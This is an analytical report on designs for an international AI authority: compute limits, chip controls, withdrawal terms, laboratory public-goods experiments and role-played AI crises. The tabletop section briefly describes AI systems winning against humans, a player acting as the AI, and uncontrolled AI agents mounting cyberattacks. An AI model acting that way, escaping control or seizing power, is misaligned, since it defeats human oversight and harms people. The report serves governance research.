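The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit somewhat below what developers used for leading open models in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

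These limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in just over four years, and a training run too small to need approval could then match one that would be banned today. They therefore also want to ban much research on AI methods, which makes the agreement far more demanding than a limit on computing power alone.

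An earlier MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same limits but a very different distribution of power. (The website accompanies a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.)

| | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
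| Inspection of a suspected site | A majority of the council approves it | Every council member must agree |
| Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Budget | All members contribute | Council members contribute |
| Changes to the treaty | Any member can block them | Only council members can block them |

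Under the later draft, nobody can outvote either great power, which removes an obvious reason for either to stay out. But the United States and China could now each veto the inspection of their own suspected sites and block a finding that they had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting both countries verify compliance themselves, using satellites and other intelligence, and by giving them everything the agreement's technical body learns. Inspectors would also monitor declared facilities without a special vote.

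If verification shows that a state is building superintelligence, any member may take "protective actions". These should normally begin with sanctions but can extend to sabotage, seizure or military attack. The threat could frighten a small state but would be much less credible between two nuclear powers, so the United States and China would keep the agreement mainly because each preferred it to a race.

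#### Who would leave, and on what terms

The United States seems the more likely of the two to leave. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American technological lead, and a new president who doubted the danger could give notice of withdrawal, as George W. Bush did for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. France and Britain might never join, since both had permanent seats in the earlier draft but have no guaranteed seat in the later one, and a French company would need a Chinese official's signature for a medium-sized training run.

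A member may leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, the usual formula in arms control, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it can still be the target of protective actions.

These terms would bind weak members much more than strong ones, because nobody could make the United States surrender its chips. They also make lawful exit much less valuable. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would lose the means to do so during the notice period, so it would have a reason to cheat or leave without notice. The draft's commentary mentions stronger measures, such as giving the United States and China switches to shut down each other's chips, or placing important data centres in third countries.

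#### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore gain only a little time to bring in everyone else.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes to attract outsiders by offering them access to members' computing clusters for beneficial uses, and to help poorer countries pay for monitoring. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could ban imports of their AI services. Rules against assisting banned research would also apply to members' citizens abroad. North Korea, which left the NPT and kept its weapons despite severe sanctions, shows the limits of this approach.

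### An agency backed by control of chips

Belfield would let frontier development continue under supervision. He proposes an International AI Agency, which would set safety standards and check that members follow them, and a Secure Chips Agreement. Under the agreement, the countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that the agency had found compliant. The NPT similarly bars its members from exporting nuclear material to non-nuclear states without international safeguards.

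Belfield's proposal gives members something valuable that outsiders do not get, a condition that is harder to meet under MIRI's halt. The benefit also recurs, because chips go out of date within a few years. A state that left could keep its existing stock but would soon fall behind. The agreement needs only a few active participants, since the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control most of the important steps in chip production. They would have their own reasons to enforce it, because a "compute haven" with lax rules would undercut their companies by attracting business, as a tax haven attracts profits.

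The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are the most likely to leave. Belfield describes both as large chip importers that lack effective frontier regulation and might resent the controls. They have the money and energy for large data centres, so they might not need membership if another supplier offered good chips. China could become that supplier. Belfield expects the agency to exclude it because of its rivalry with the United States, fears of espionage and its objection to existing export controls. In 2024 he thought China was years, if not decades, from making comparable chips on its own. The agreement would lose its leverage over the Gulf states at about the time China caught up.

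The suppliers themselves would be hard to discipline. If the United States broke the agency's rules, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to withhold chips or machines from an ally that helps protect them. Belfield accepts that others may see the arrangement as unfairly dividing states into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not, a common complaint about the NPT.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that such a system would take a long time to build. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, opened the NPT for signature in 1968 and agreed on a standard model for inspections only in the early 1970s.

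### Sharing the benefits

The nuclear agency's second task is to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Belfield wants an AI agency to have a dual mandate too, so that states would join for help with skills and computing infrastructure as well as for safety. He cites a French government commission that proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

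Such benefits would mainly attract states that are behind in AI, and they would have to be worth more than what members could get elsewhere. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so access to a leader's closed models would give members a fairly short advantage, but access to computing power is harder to replace.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with built-in guarantees could let a leading state share a powerful model safely. Recipients could use the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. Permanent access would address the fear that a promise of shared benefits might not last. But a state that could keep the model after leaving would have less reason to stay. If the leader could withdraw access, members would be less likely to leave and more dependent on the leader.

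The United States would be most likely to leave such a scheme, because it would supply much of the technology and receive little AI in return. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise not to use AI to threaten others' security. States that are behind may instead want sharing or limits on the leaders, and they have a reason to demand these early, before they lose the military and economic influence to insist on them.

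### Chips that need several powers' permission

Chips could also enforce an agreement directly. In a design that Aarne and Petrie describe, each AI chip would contain a secure processor that permits only computations allowed by a shared set of rules. The rules might, for example, forbid training above a certain size unless the model passes safety tests. The system would work as follows:

1. A few major states or blocs act as approvers, and new rules take effect only if all of them sign.
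2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, for example three months.
3. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, some of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.
4. If nobody renews the rules, the chips stop working or fall back on a basic set of permissions.

Requiring every approver's signature protects against abuse. No group could write a rule that slowed a rival's chips, because the rival would refuse to sign. It also risks deadlock, because the approver least worried about a danger can block any new restriction. If each approver independently had an 80% chance of supporting a restriction, three would all agree about half the time, but ten would do so only 11% of the time.

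Supermajority voting makes it easier to change the rules but lets the majority impose changes on the minority. If a change needs k of n votes, a state needs at least n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, but the others would then still have the k votes they need.) For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. A major power would probably refuse to join without enough votes to block changes, because the others could combine against it, for instance to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major powers to end up with vetoes under either system.

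The number of signatures needed to extend old rules involves a separate trade-off. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Smallest group that can keep the old rules in force | Smallest group that can let them expire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring fewer signatures for an extension makes it harder to block, but generally makes reform easier to block. If one signature is enough, no approver can pressure the others by threatening to let their chips stop, but a single power can preserve rules that the other two want to tighten. If all three must sign, any one of them can demand concessions from the others every three months. If two must sign, any pair can put pressure on the third.

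Chips could reduce the danger of hostage-taking by always allowing small computations and the use of models already judged safe. A failure to agree would then stop frontier research without shutting down hospitals or banks. Aarne and Petrie compare this guarantee to a bill of rights, but think it would be very difficult to build at first. They also think major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

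Small states would have little influence over the rules and so little reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could share one approver's position.

A member could not suddenly abandon such an agreement, because it could not by itself rewrite the rules on its chips. It could leave gradually by producing chips without the secure processor, which would give the others time to respond. China is the most likely to do so, because it is already trying to build every part of the chip supply chain at home and would have a strong reason to escape a system in which the United States could let China's permissions expire. But no country can yet make the most advanced chips alone.

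Despite this protection against sudden exit, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Its members could respond to a violation immediately, so a cheater would have a smaller head start and, in their model, less reason to cheat. Under shared control, a state that escaped the rules could gain a large advantage while the others were bound by them. Rival governments would also have to trust the chips' design, and Aarne and Petrie doubt existing commercial security would be good enough.

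### Whether such a body can form at all

Some researchers think governments are not yet considering the question these designs address. In March 2026, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues judged binding coordination on many aspects of AI "close to impossible" in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report for the British policy institute Chatham House. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Other countries worry more about falling behind than about weak rules.

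Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a bargain about one problem may look irrelevant by the time leaders sign it. The European Union's AI Act nearly failed for this reason. Officials had negotiated it as a technical law about products, but national leaders reopened the compromises when AI became politically important. Leicht also points to an American plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Few governments fought over their place in it, which suggests they had not understood what was at stake. The United States dropped the plan in May 2025.

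Both works say international rules will probably follow a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced new rules for banks. Leicht thinks there will be several narrow deals instead of one general agreement, and gives the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as a model. They recommend drafting short, modular agreements now so that leaders can adopt them quickly.

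States can reach agreement without a crisis. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons without waiting for a disaster, a precedent that Scher and colleagues cite. But those weapons had limited military value, whereas governments expect a great deal from frontier AI. A crisis also doesn't guarantee coordination, since Wilkinson and colleagues describe the world's response to COVID-19 as disjointed.

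An agreement made in a crisis might also be easier to leave. Governments would join when they were most afraid, and some would regret it once the fear had passed. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after joining it. A hurried treaty could also create the badly designed central body that Cihon and colleagues warn about. Both risks are reasons to draft agreements early, even if nobody will sign them yet.

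#### China's political system

Treaty designs may also misjudge how China is governed. The MIRI draft relies partly on whistleblowers, and members would have to protect them from punishment, cancel confidentiality agreements that silence them and offer them asylum. One of its precedents is a 1949 American law that let the Central Intelligence Agency bring foreign defectors to the United States. The Chinese Communist Party controls China's courts and treats much information about strategic technology as secret, so its leaders would probably see such protections as help for foreign spies. The United States could not expect Chinese employees to report violations as freely as American employees would.

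Scher and colleagues believe world leaders would find the political will to act if they understood the danger. But a ruling party could accept that superintelligence is dangerous and still refuse inspections it thought would weaken its control at home. The sceptics do not examine this possibility closely either. Leicht claims no expertise on China and leaves its internal incentives aside.

China's system allows some international inspections. China has belonged to the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and admits international inspectors to its chemical plants. It would have to reveal much more under the MIRI draft, because developers would have to submit all the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and the technical body would share what it learned with the United States. Belfield proposes beginning with remote cryptographic checks, which would be less demanding for China because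 they would not reveal the content of a computation.

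## What laboratory games and simulated AI crises show

Proposals for an AI authority depend on assumptions about how governments would respond to an enforcer. Nobody can test these assumptions by running trials on governments, but economists have run experiments in which people with real money at stake choose whether to be subject to an enforcer. Other researchers have asked officials and experts to act out an AI crisis.

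### The public-goods game

The standard laboratory test of free-riding is the public-goods game. For example, four players might each start with 20 tokens, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the fund returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing. At the end, players exchange their tokens for money.

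Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. But if one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24. The states in de Figueiredo and Weingast's first game face the same conflict. Experimenters can add an enforcer to the game and see whether players accept it.

### Moving between groups with and without punishment

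In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 subjects played 30 rounds in seven separate populations of 12. At the start of each round, every player joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, so players could leave the sanctioning group and later return. They then decided how many of 20 tokens to give to their group's fund. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw what the others had given and could spend these tokens on rewards or punishments. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target.

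If all 12 players were in the sanctioning group, one who kept 20 tokens instead of contributing them would gain about 17. Six tokens spent on punishing that player would take away 18, cancelling the gain. Only about a fifth of the high contributors punished low contributors, but in a group of 12, two people spending three tokens each would be enough to cancel it.

At first, only 37% of players chose the group with sanctions, and those who did earned less than the others. After about five rounds the sanctioning group was ahead. By the last round it had 93% of the players. They gave 19 of their 20 tokens on average and earned 51, close to the maximum of 52 for a group that contributes everything and punishes nobody. Gürerk and colleagues describe the group without sanctions as fully depopulated, although six of the 84 players were still in it in the final round.

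Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities.

| Laboratory | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 |
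| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five of the seven laboratories met every criterion for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance, and in Oxford more than a third of players ended up in the group without sanctions. The initial reluctance to accept sanctions did not recur, since more than half of the players in every city chose them in the first round. But in every city, the players who chose sanctions earned less in that round than those who avoided them.

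People therefore had a reason to avoid enforcement early on, when members were paying to punish each other and had not yet gained much from it, but they did not avoid it in general. An AI authority might also struggle to keep members in its first years. The players could return in any round, and before choosing they saw what each group had earned on average. A state that left an AI authority would not have such a clear comparison, and if it built a much more powerful model while outside, it might never want to return.

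The experiment also gave players a stronger reason to stay than states would have under an AI agreement. A player who left the sanctioning group stopped receiving anything from its fund, whereas a state outside an AI agreement would still be safer because of the members' restraint. And the players punished each other directly, which is more like governments sanctioning a cheat than an agency using its own powers. Lo Iacono and colleagues suggest testing central sanctions as a rival to peer punishment.

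Some evidence suggests that when players can choose between punishing each other and paying in advance for a common punisher, the common punisher takes hold only if it also punishes people who contribute to the shared fund but do not pay for the punisher. An AI inspectorate might likewise have to penalise members that obeyed its limits but did not pay their dues. Central punishment can be fairer. In an experiment that the economist Fehr helped to run, judges almost never punished players for cooperating, whereas players who punish each other directly sometimes do, for example in revenge.

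### Forming an organisation that binds its members

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied a choice closer to signing a treaty, because players who stayed outside the organisation still received its benefits. They had in mind bodies such as the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, which limits government deficits, and the Kyoto Protocol. Groups of four played a game with three steps:

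1. Each player decides whether to take part in an organisation.
2. Those who want to take part vote on whether to create it, and one vote against is enough to stop it.
3. Everyone decides how much to give to the common fund. If the organisation exists, its members must give everything, while outsiders can give nothing.

In one version, each token in the fund paid 0.4 to every player, as in the example above. An organisation of three is worth creating, because its members get 24 tokens each instead of 20 (leaving aside the cost of running it). The outsider gets 44. If one of the three left, the remaining two would get 16 each and would vote against the organisation, so none of the three wants to leave. Standard theory therefore predicts an organisation of three members with one free-rider outside it, much as Barrett's model predicts small treaties. In another version, each token paid 0.65,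 and two members were enough to make an organisation worth creating.

The players often created organisations, which increased both contributions and earnings. But Kosfeld and colleagues found that players were unwilling to create an organisation that let somebody benefit without contributing. When only three of the four players were willing to join, they typically voted the organisation down and earned 20 tokens each, although they could have earned 24 each by letting the fourth player free-ride.

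This refusal made staying out much less attractive. A player who expected the other three to go ahead would stay out and collect 44 tokens. A player who expected them to refuse could expect only 20 tokens from staying out, compared with 32 from joining. Barrett doubted that states could credibly threaten to abandon a treaty when one of them refused to join. The players in this experiment made that threat credible because they disliked being exploited more than they valued four tokens.

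Governments might behave similarly. If the United States and China each refused any AI agreement that the other had not signed, neither could free-ride on the other. But one state could then prevent a useful agreement among most of the leading developers by holding out. The players lost little by voting an organisation down, and they could try again in the next round. A government that believed a partial agreement would substantially reduce the risk of a catastrophe would have a stronger reason than the players did to accept a free-rider.

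The organisation in the experiment could also bind every member equally, which real ones often can't. In 2003, for example, EU finance ministers suspended the procedure for penalising France and Germany under the Stability and Growth Pact. The experiment shows that people are willing to create an enforcer that works, but they might be much less willing if they expected it to spare its strongest members.

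### When nobody knows where the danger lies

In both experiments, each additional token produced the same benefit. With some dangers, contributions instead achieve little until their total reaches a threshold, which is enough to prevent disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested such a danger with 400 students in groups of ten, who had to contribute enough to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only a range that contained it. The experimenters separately varied whether players knew how much money the catastrophe would cost them.

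Groups usually prevented the catastrophe as long as they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the cost made little difference. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

In a simplified example, ten players have 20 tokens each, and each will lose 20 unless the group gives at least 100 in total. If each has promised 10, a player who breaks the promise saves 10 but loses 20. Nobody gains by cheating, so the group only has to agree on how much each player gives.

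Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any value between 50 and 150. Once the group has given 50 tokens, each further token reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 2 tokens to the ten players together but only 0.2 to the player who gives the token, so each player would rather keep their own tokens and have the others give more.

Reducing the uncertainty can restore cooperation. If the threshold lies between 95 and 105, each token given within that range reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and is worth 2 to the player who gives it. The cutoff for cooperation is a range 20 tokens wide, where each token is worth exactly 1 to its giver. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested the prediction that cooperation would succeed below such a cutoff and fail above it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate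 Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour was very sensitive to the amount of uncertainty.

The players' promises were also less reliable when the threshold was unknown. Before playing, they could propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution. Proposals, pledges and contributions were closely related when players knew the threshold, but when they didn't, they pledged less than their proposals implied and then gave less than they had pledged. They still gave more than when contributions had only gradual effects, so an uncertain threshold may be better than none. In a related experiment, groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly.

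For frontier AI, the threshold might be the amount of compute or the level of capability at which a model could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where it is. A treaty can set a precise limit, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft, but a government may still think it could exceed it slightly without much danger. Research that showed where the danger begins could therefore do more to hold an agreement together than further research on how bad the catastrophe would be.

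Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could not create an enforcer, so it shows when a group needs one but not whether the group would accept one. If the threshold is known, a body that publishes targets and lets members coordinate might be enough. In the example with a wide range, the group would need to penalise members more than 0.8 tokens for each token they withheld. Governments would then have the most reason to resist joining when enforcement was most needed.

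The subjects in these laboratory experiments were mostly students playing for modest sums, and they had roughly equal power. None could win a lasting advantage over the others by leaving, as the governments leading in AI might hope to. The values chosen for the game also matter. Lo Iacono and colleagues call the values in the original sanctioning experiment rather arbitrary, and leave open how expensive punishment could become before people stopped preferring it. They also warn against applying their results to places with different cultural traditions.

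### Role-played AI crises

Tabletop exercises give players unequal power and a plausible reason to race, but make it harder to tell what caused the outcome. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the future of AI, usually four teams play technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. The developers' published analysis draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play.

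International agreements came up repeatedly in these games, as did challenges to them. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the developers found that companies generally ended up racing, and that they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. An agreement could therefore fail because companies misled the governments that had signed it, or because a government did not believe it would survive losing the race. Such breakdowns happened more than once, but the evidence does not reliably show how often agreements formed or failed, because it comes from the organisers' experience of games that differed from each other.

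RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of shorter exercises. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of players' time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions for ten to sixteen people, who are chosen for their careers and knowledge and don't have to prepare. They usually play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. After their first decision, they receive news that changes the situation and must decide again.

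*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. The players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at every intellectual task. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

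The players disagreed about whether to race or to seek an understanding with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding. How much instability players would risk in relations with China depended on how long they expected the advantage of reaching AGI first to last. These judgements correspond to the risk of catastrophe and the value of winning in Aarne and Petrie's model. The players' disagreements suggest that officials within one government may differ on both, so a change of personnel could be enough to make a state leave an agreement.

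No agreement could form in these runs, because nobody played China. The same was true of the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, in which a huge cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls. Until the players knew this, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. A similar incident could break a real AI agreement if members blamed each other for it, so a central body that could quickly establish the cause might help to keep members in the agreement. The players wanted the US government to be able to do this, but noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

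*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different danger, the use of AI to help make biological weapons. Its ten exercises involved 119 participants, whose proposals included better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. An international inspectorate could provide some of this monitoring, but the participants were considering the United States' own needs.

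RAND also ran three sessions in Europe, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals use a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. A competitor then releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lose the leverage they had over the first developer. The designers wrote this loss of leverage into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that it would happen. The exercise does show how a rule that binds one developer can lose much of its effect once another model is freely available.

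The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, runs exercises that include rival states and a player who acts as the AI system. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably have planned better than he did, and that his weaker plans would have made it easier for the human players to keep control.

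One person who played two of these exercises reported opposite results. In the first, an unusually competent and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, but there was no pause, and the AI systems won easily.

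The player attributed this to the United States having more compute and more international influence. Without a deal, it could expect to win the race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the benefits. China had nothing comparable to offer an American government that did not want to stop. This fits the earlier models, in which the leader is the hardest state to bring in. But the organisers ran each scenario only once and decided in advance which government would want a pause. Another player thought China could have pushed harder for a deal. The second scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to negotiate.

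Invited players may also behave differently from officials whose country is actually at risk. The players know the crisis will end within hours, and people who accept an invitation to play may already take AGI more seriously than the average minister.

### Public support for binding agreements

Voters can make it easier or harder for a government to join an agreement and stay in it. Survey experiments test this by describing different agreements to randomly chosen groups of people. The closest large examples are about climate change. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, included more countries, shared the costs fairly and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. These preferences were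 similar in all four countries, which suggests that enforcement does not by itself turn the public against an agreement.

Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found less concern about what other countries do. Most people wanted their country to follow the same policy whether or not others cut emissions, although many supported penalties for countries that did not. The two results are compatible, since someone may prefer a treaty with more members and still think their country should act without one.

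Support for limits on AI might depend more on what rivals do than support for emissions cuts does. A country that cuts its emissions alone bears the expense, but one that stops training frontier models alone might also fear for its security. Neither study included a question on whether people would be more willing to join a treaty if their country could leave later, so they do not test the argument that exit clauses encourage participation. Respondents also gave up nothing by approving of a hypothetical treaty, and their answers might change once a real one threatened jobs or a national AI company.

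## What the record of withdrawals from international organisations shows

States rarely leave international organisations, because leaving means giving up a membership they may have spent years negotiating, whereas players in an experiment can leave a group and rejoin it a few minutes later. But there have been enough departures since the First World War for researchers to count and compare them.

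*Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) uses news archives to identify exits since 1914, because organisations do not report departures to a common register. It covers only formal organisations, which Good Authority, a political science website, describes as bodies with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. The standard catalogue lists 534 of them. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), a briefing for the United Nations University, reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no recent increase. In about 100 other cases, the organisation suspended the state.

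*International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) uses an earlier version of the data, with 188 withdrawals among more than 160,000 observations, each covering one state's membership of one organisation in one year. About one membership in 860 ended each year. At this rate, each member of a forty-member AI agency would have about a 2% chance of leaving within twenty years, and the agency would have about a 60% chance of losing at least one member in that time.

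These counts leave out states that never joined, states that stayed and cheated, and treaties without a secretariat, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Leaving a treaty is also rare. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications.

### Which states leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are more likely to leave an organisation when they are dissatisfied with it, when their preferences differ from those of other members, and when their power is declining. A declining state expects to have less influence later, so it has a reason to force a decision now, while a rising state can wait. By this reasoning, a country whose lead in AI was shrinking would be more likely to leave than a country that was catching up.

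The evidence on preferences is stronger than the evidence on power. Using votes in the UN General Assembly to measure preferences, Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild also find that outliers leave more often, but they find no significant effect of changes in military capability. Preferences are still a poor guide to individual cases. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* notes that many states whose preferences would predict a withdrawal never leave. Nationalism and populism do not consistently predict exit either, although they have contributed to some departures.

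Many withdrawals happened during conflicts between blocs. The Axis powers and some European and Latin American countries left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization between 1935 and 1940. The Soviet Union and its neighbours left several global organisations between 1949 and 1952 and formed their own. These departures followed alliances, which suggests that rivalry was the main cause, rather than the powers of any one organisation. The International Whaling Commission, by contrast, lost members over one of its own decisions. After it agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, some of the states that objected left, including Iceland and eventually Japan. A halt to frontier AI development would also ban a profitable activity, and the states giving it up would lose far more than the whaling states did.

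One state's exit does not usually lead to others unless it is a leading state. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 2012, eight more states left by 2017, although they may have shared Britain's complaints rather than followed its example. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's model, a member is about twenty times as likely to leave in the year after the organisation's largest economy leaves. If each member of the forty-member agency decided separately, this would raise the chance of another departure within a year from about 4% to about 60%.

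### Leaving as a way to bargain

According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate change. A dissatisfied state first uses its vote, its funding and ordinary diplomacy, and if these fail, it threatens to leave, which makes the other members consider what they would lose. If they still refuse, it may leave in the hope that its absence will change their minds. Because leaving also harms the departing state, it shows that the complaint is serious.

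States carry out only about one in ten threats to leave international organisations, which suggests that many of the threats are bargaining moves. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained lower costs and stayed. Bargaining explains threats better than it explains departures, because a state whose threat succeeds has no reason to leave. The withdrawals in the data are therefore mostly cases in which bargaining failed or never happened. Canada, for example, left three organisations after an austerity budget in the early 2010s, mainly to save money.

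About half of the states that leave eventually return, although a return does not prove that the bargaining worked. South Africa rejoined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1993 because apartheid was ending, not because the organisation had reformed to attract it. The United States returned to UNESCO in 2003 after the organisation had cut its budget and changed its hiring, but the US government also wanted international support for the Iraq war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that exit alone rarely produces fundamental reform.

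A country that left an AI authority might rejoin too late. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011 and rejoined six, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024). The shortest of these six absences lasted five years, and the median was 14. In five years outside an AI authority, a country could train several generations of models.

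### What a state loses by leaving

Leaving an international organisation can damage a state's reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that analysts rate a country as a greater political risk after it withdraws, and that other states become less likely to sign treaties with it or elect it to the UN Security Council. Material losses are limited on average, at least for states leaving economic organisations. States may choose to leave when they expect to lose little, so a state forced out at random might suffer more.

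Schmidt's results suggest that withdrawing from a treaty mostly damages a state's relations with the remaining members. He compared how often members and non-members ratified other agreements with a state before and after it withdrew. Over the next seven years, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing state, while non-members showed no similar change. If every state were simply updating its view of the departing state's reliability, non-members should have reacted too. The damage spread to agreements on other subjects only after withdrawals from security and economic treaties, and an AI agreement would probably be one of these.

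These penalties would have little effect on the states that matter most for AI. The United States and China have permanent seats on the Security Council, so they do not need to be elected to it. Losing about one new agreement in thirteen would also do little to deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI.

### Whether organisations survive departures

The 2024 study followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counts as dead if it has fewer than three members, holds no plenary meeting for ten years or closes its secretariat. Mergers and replacements do not count as deaths. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) includes them in *Death of international organizations* and found that more than a third of the organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist.

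Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas use a survival model, which estimates an organisation's risk of dying in a given year if it has lasted until then. They compare organisations of the same age to test whether an organisation was more likely to die if a member had announced its withdrawal the year before. They adjust for other influences, such as region, purpose, number of members and the world wars. The table converts the published coefficients into multiples of the normal risk.

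| Departure in the previous year | Risk of death compared with no such departure | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional 10% of members | 1.2 times | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take the first two results as support for their view that ordinary withdrawals do not cause organisations to cease to exist. The intervals are wide, so the data can't rule out a large effect. In an average year, 0.7% of organisations cease to exist and 1.4% have a member announce its withdrawal, so the two rarely occur close together.

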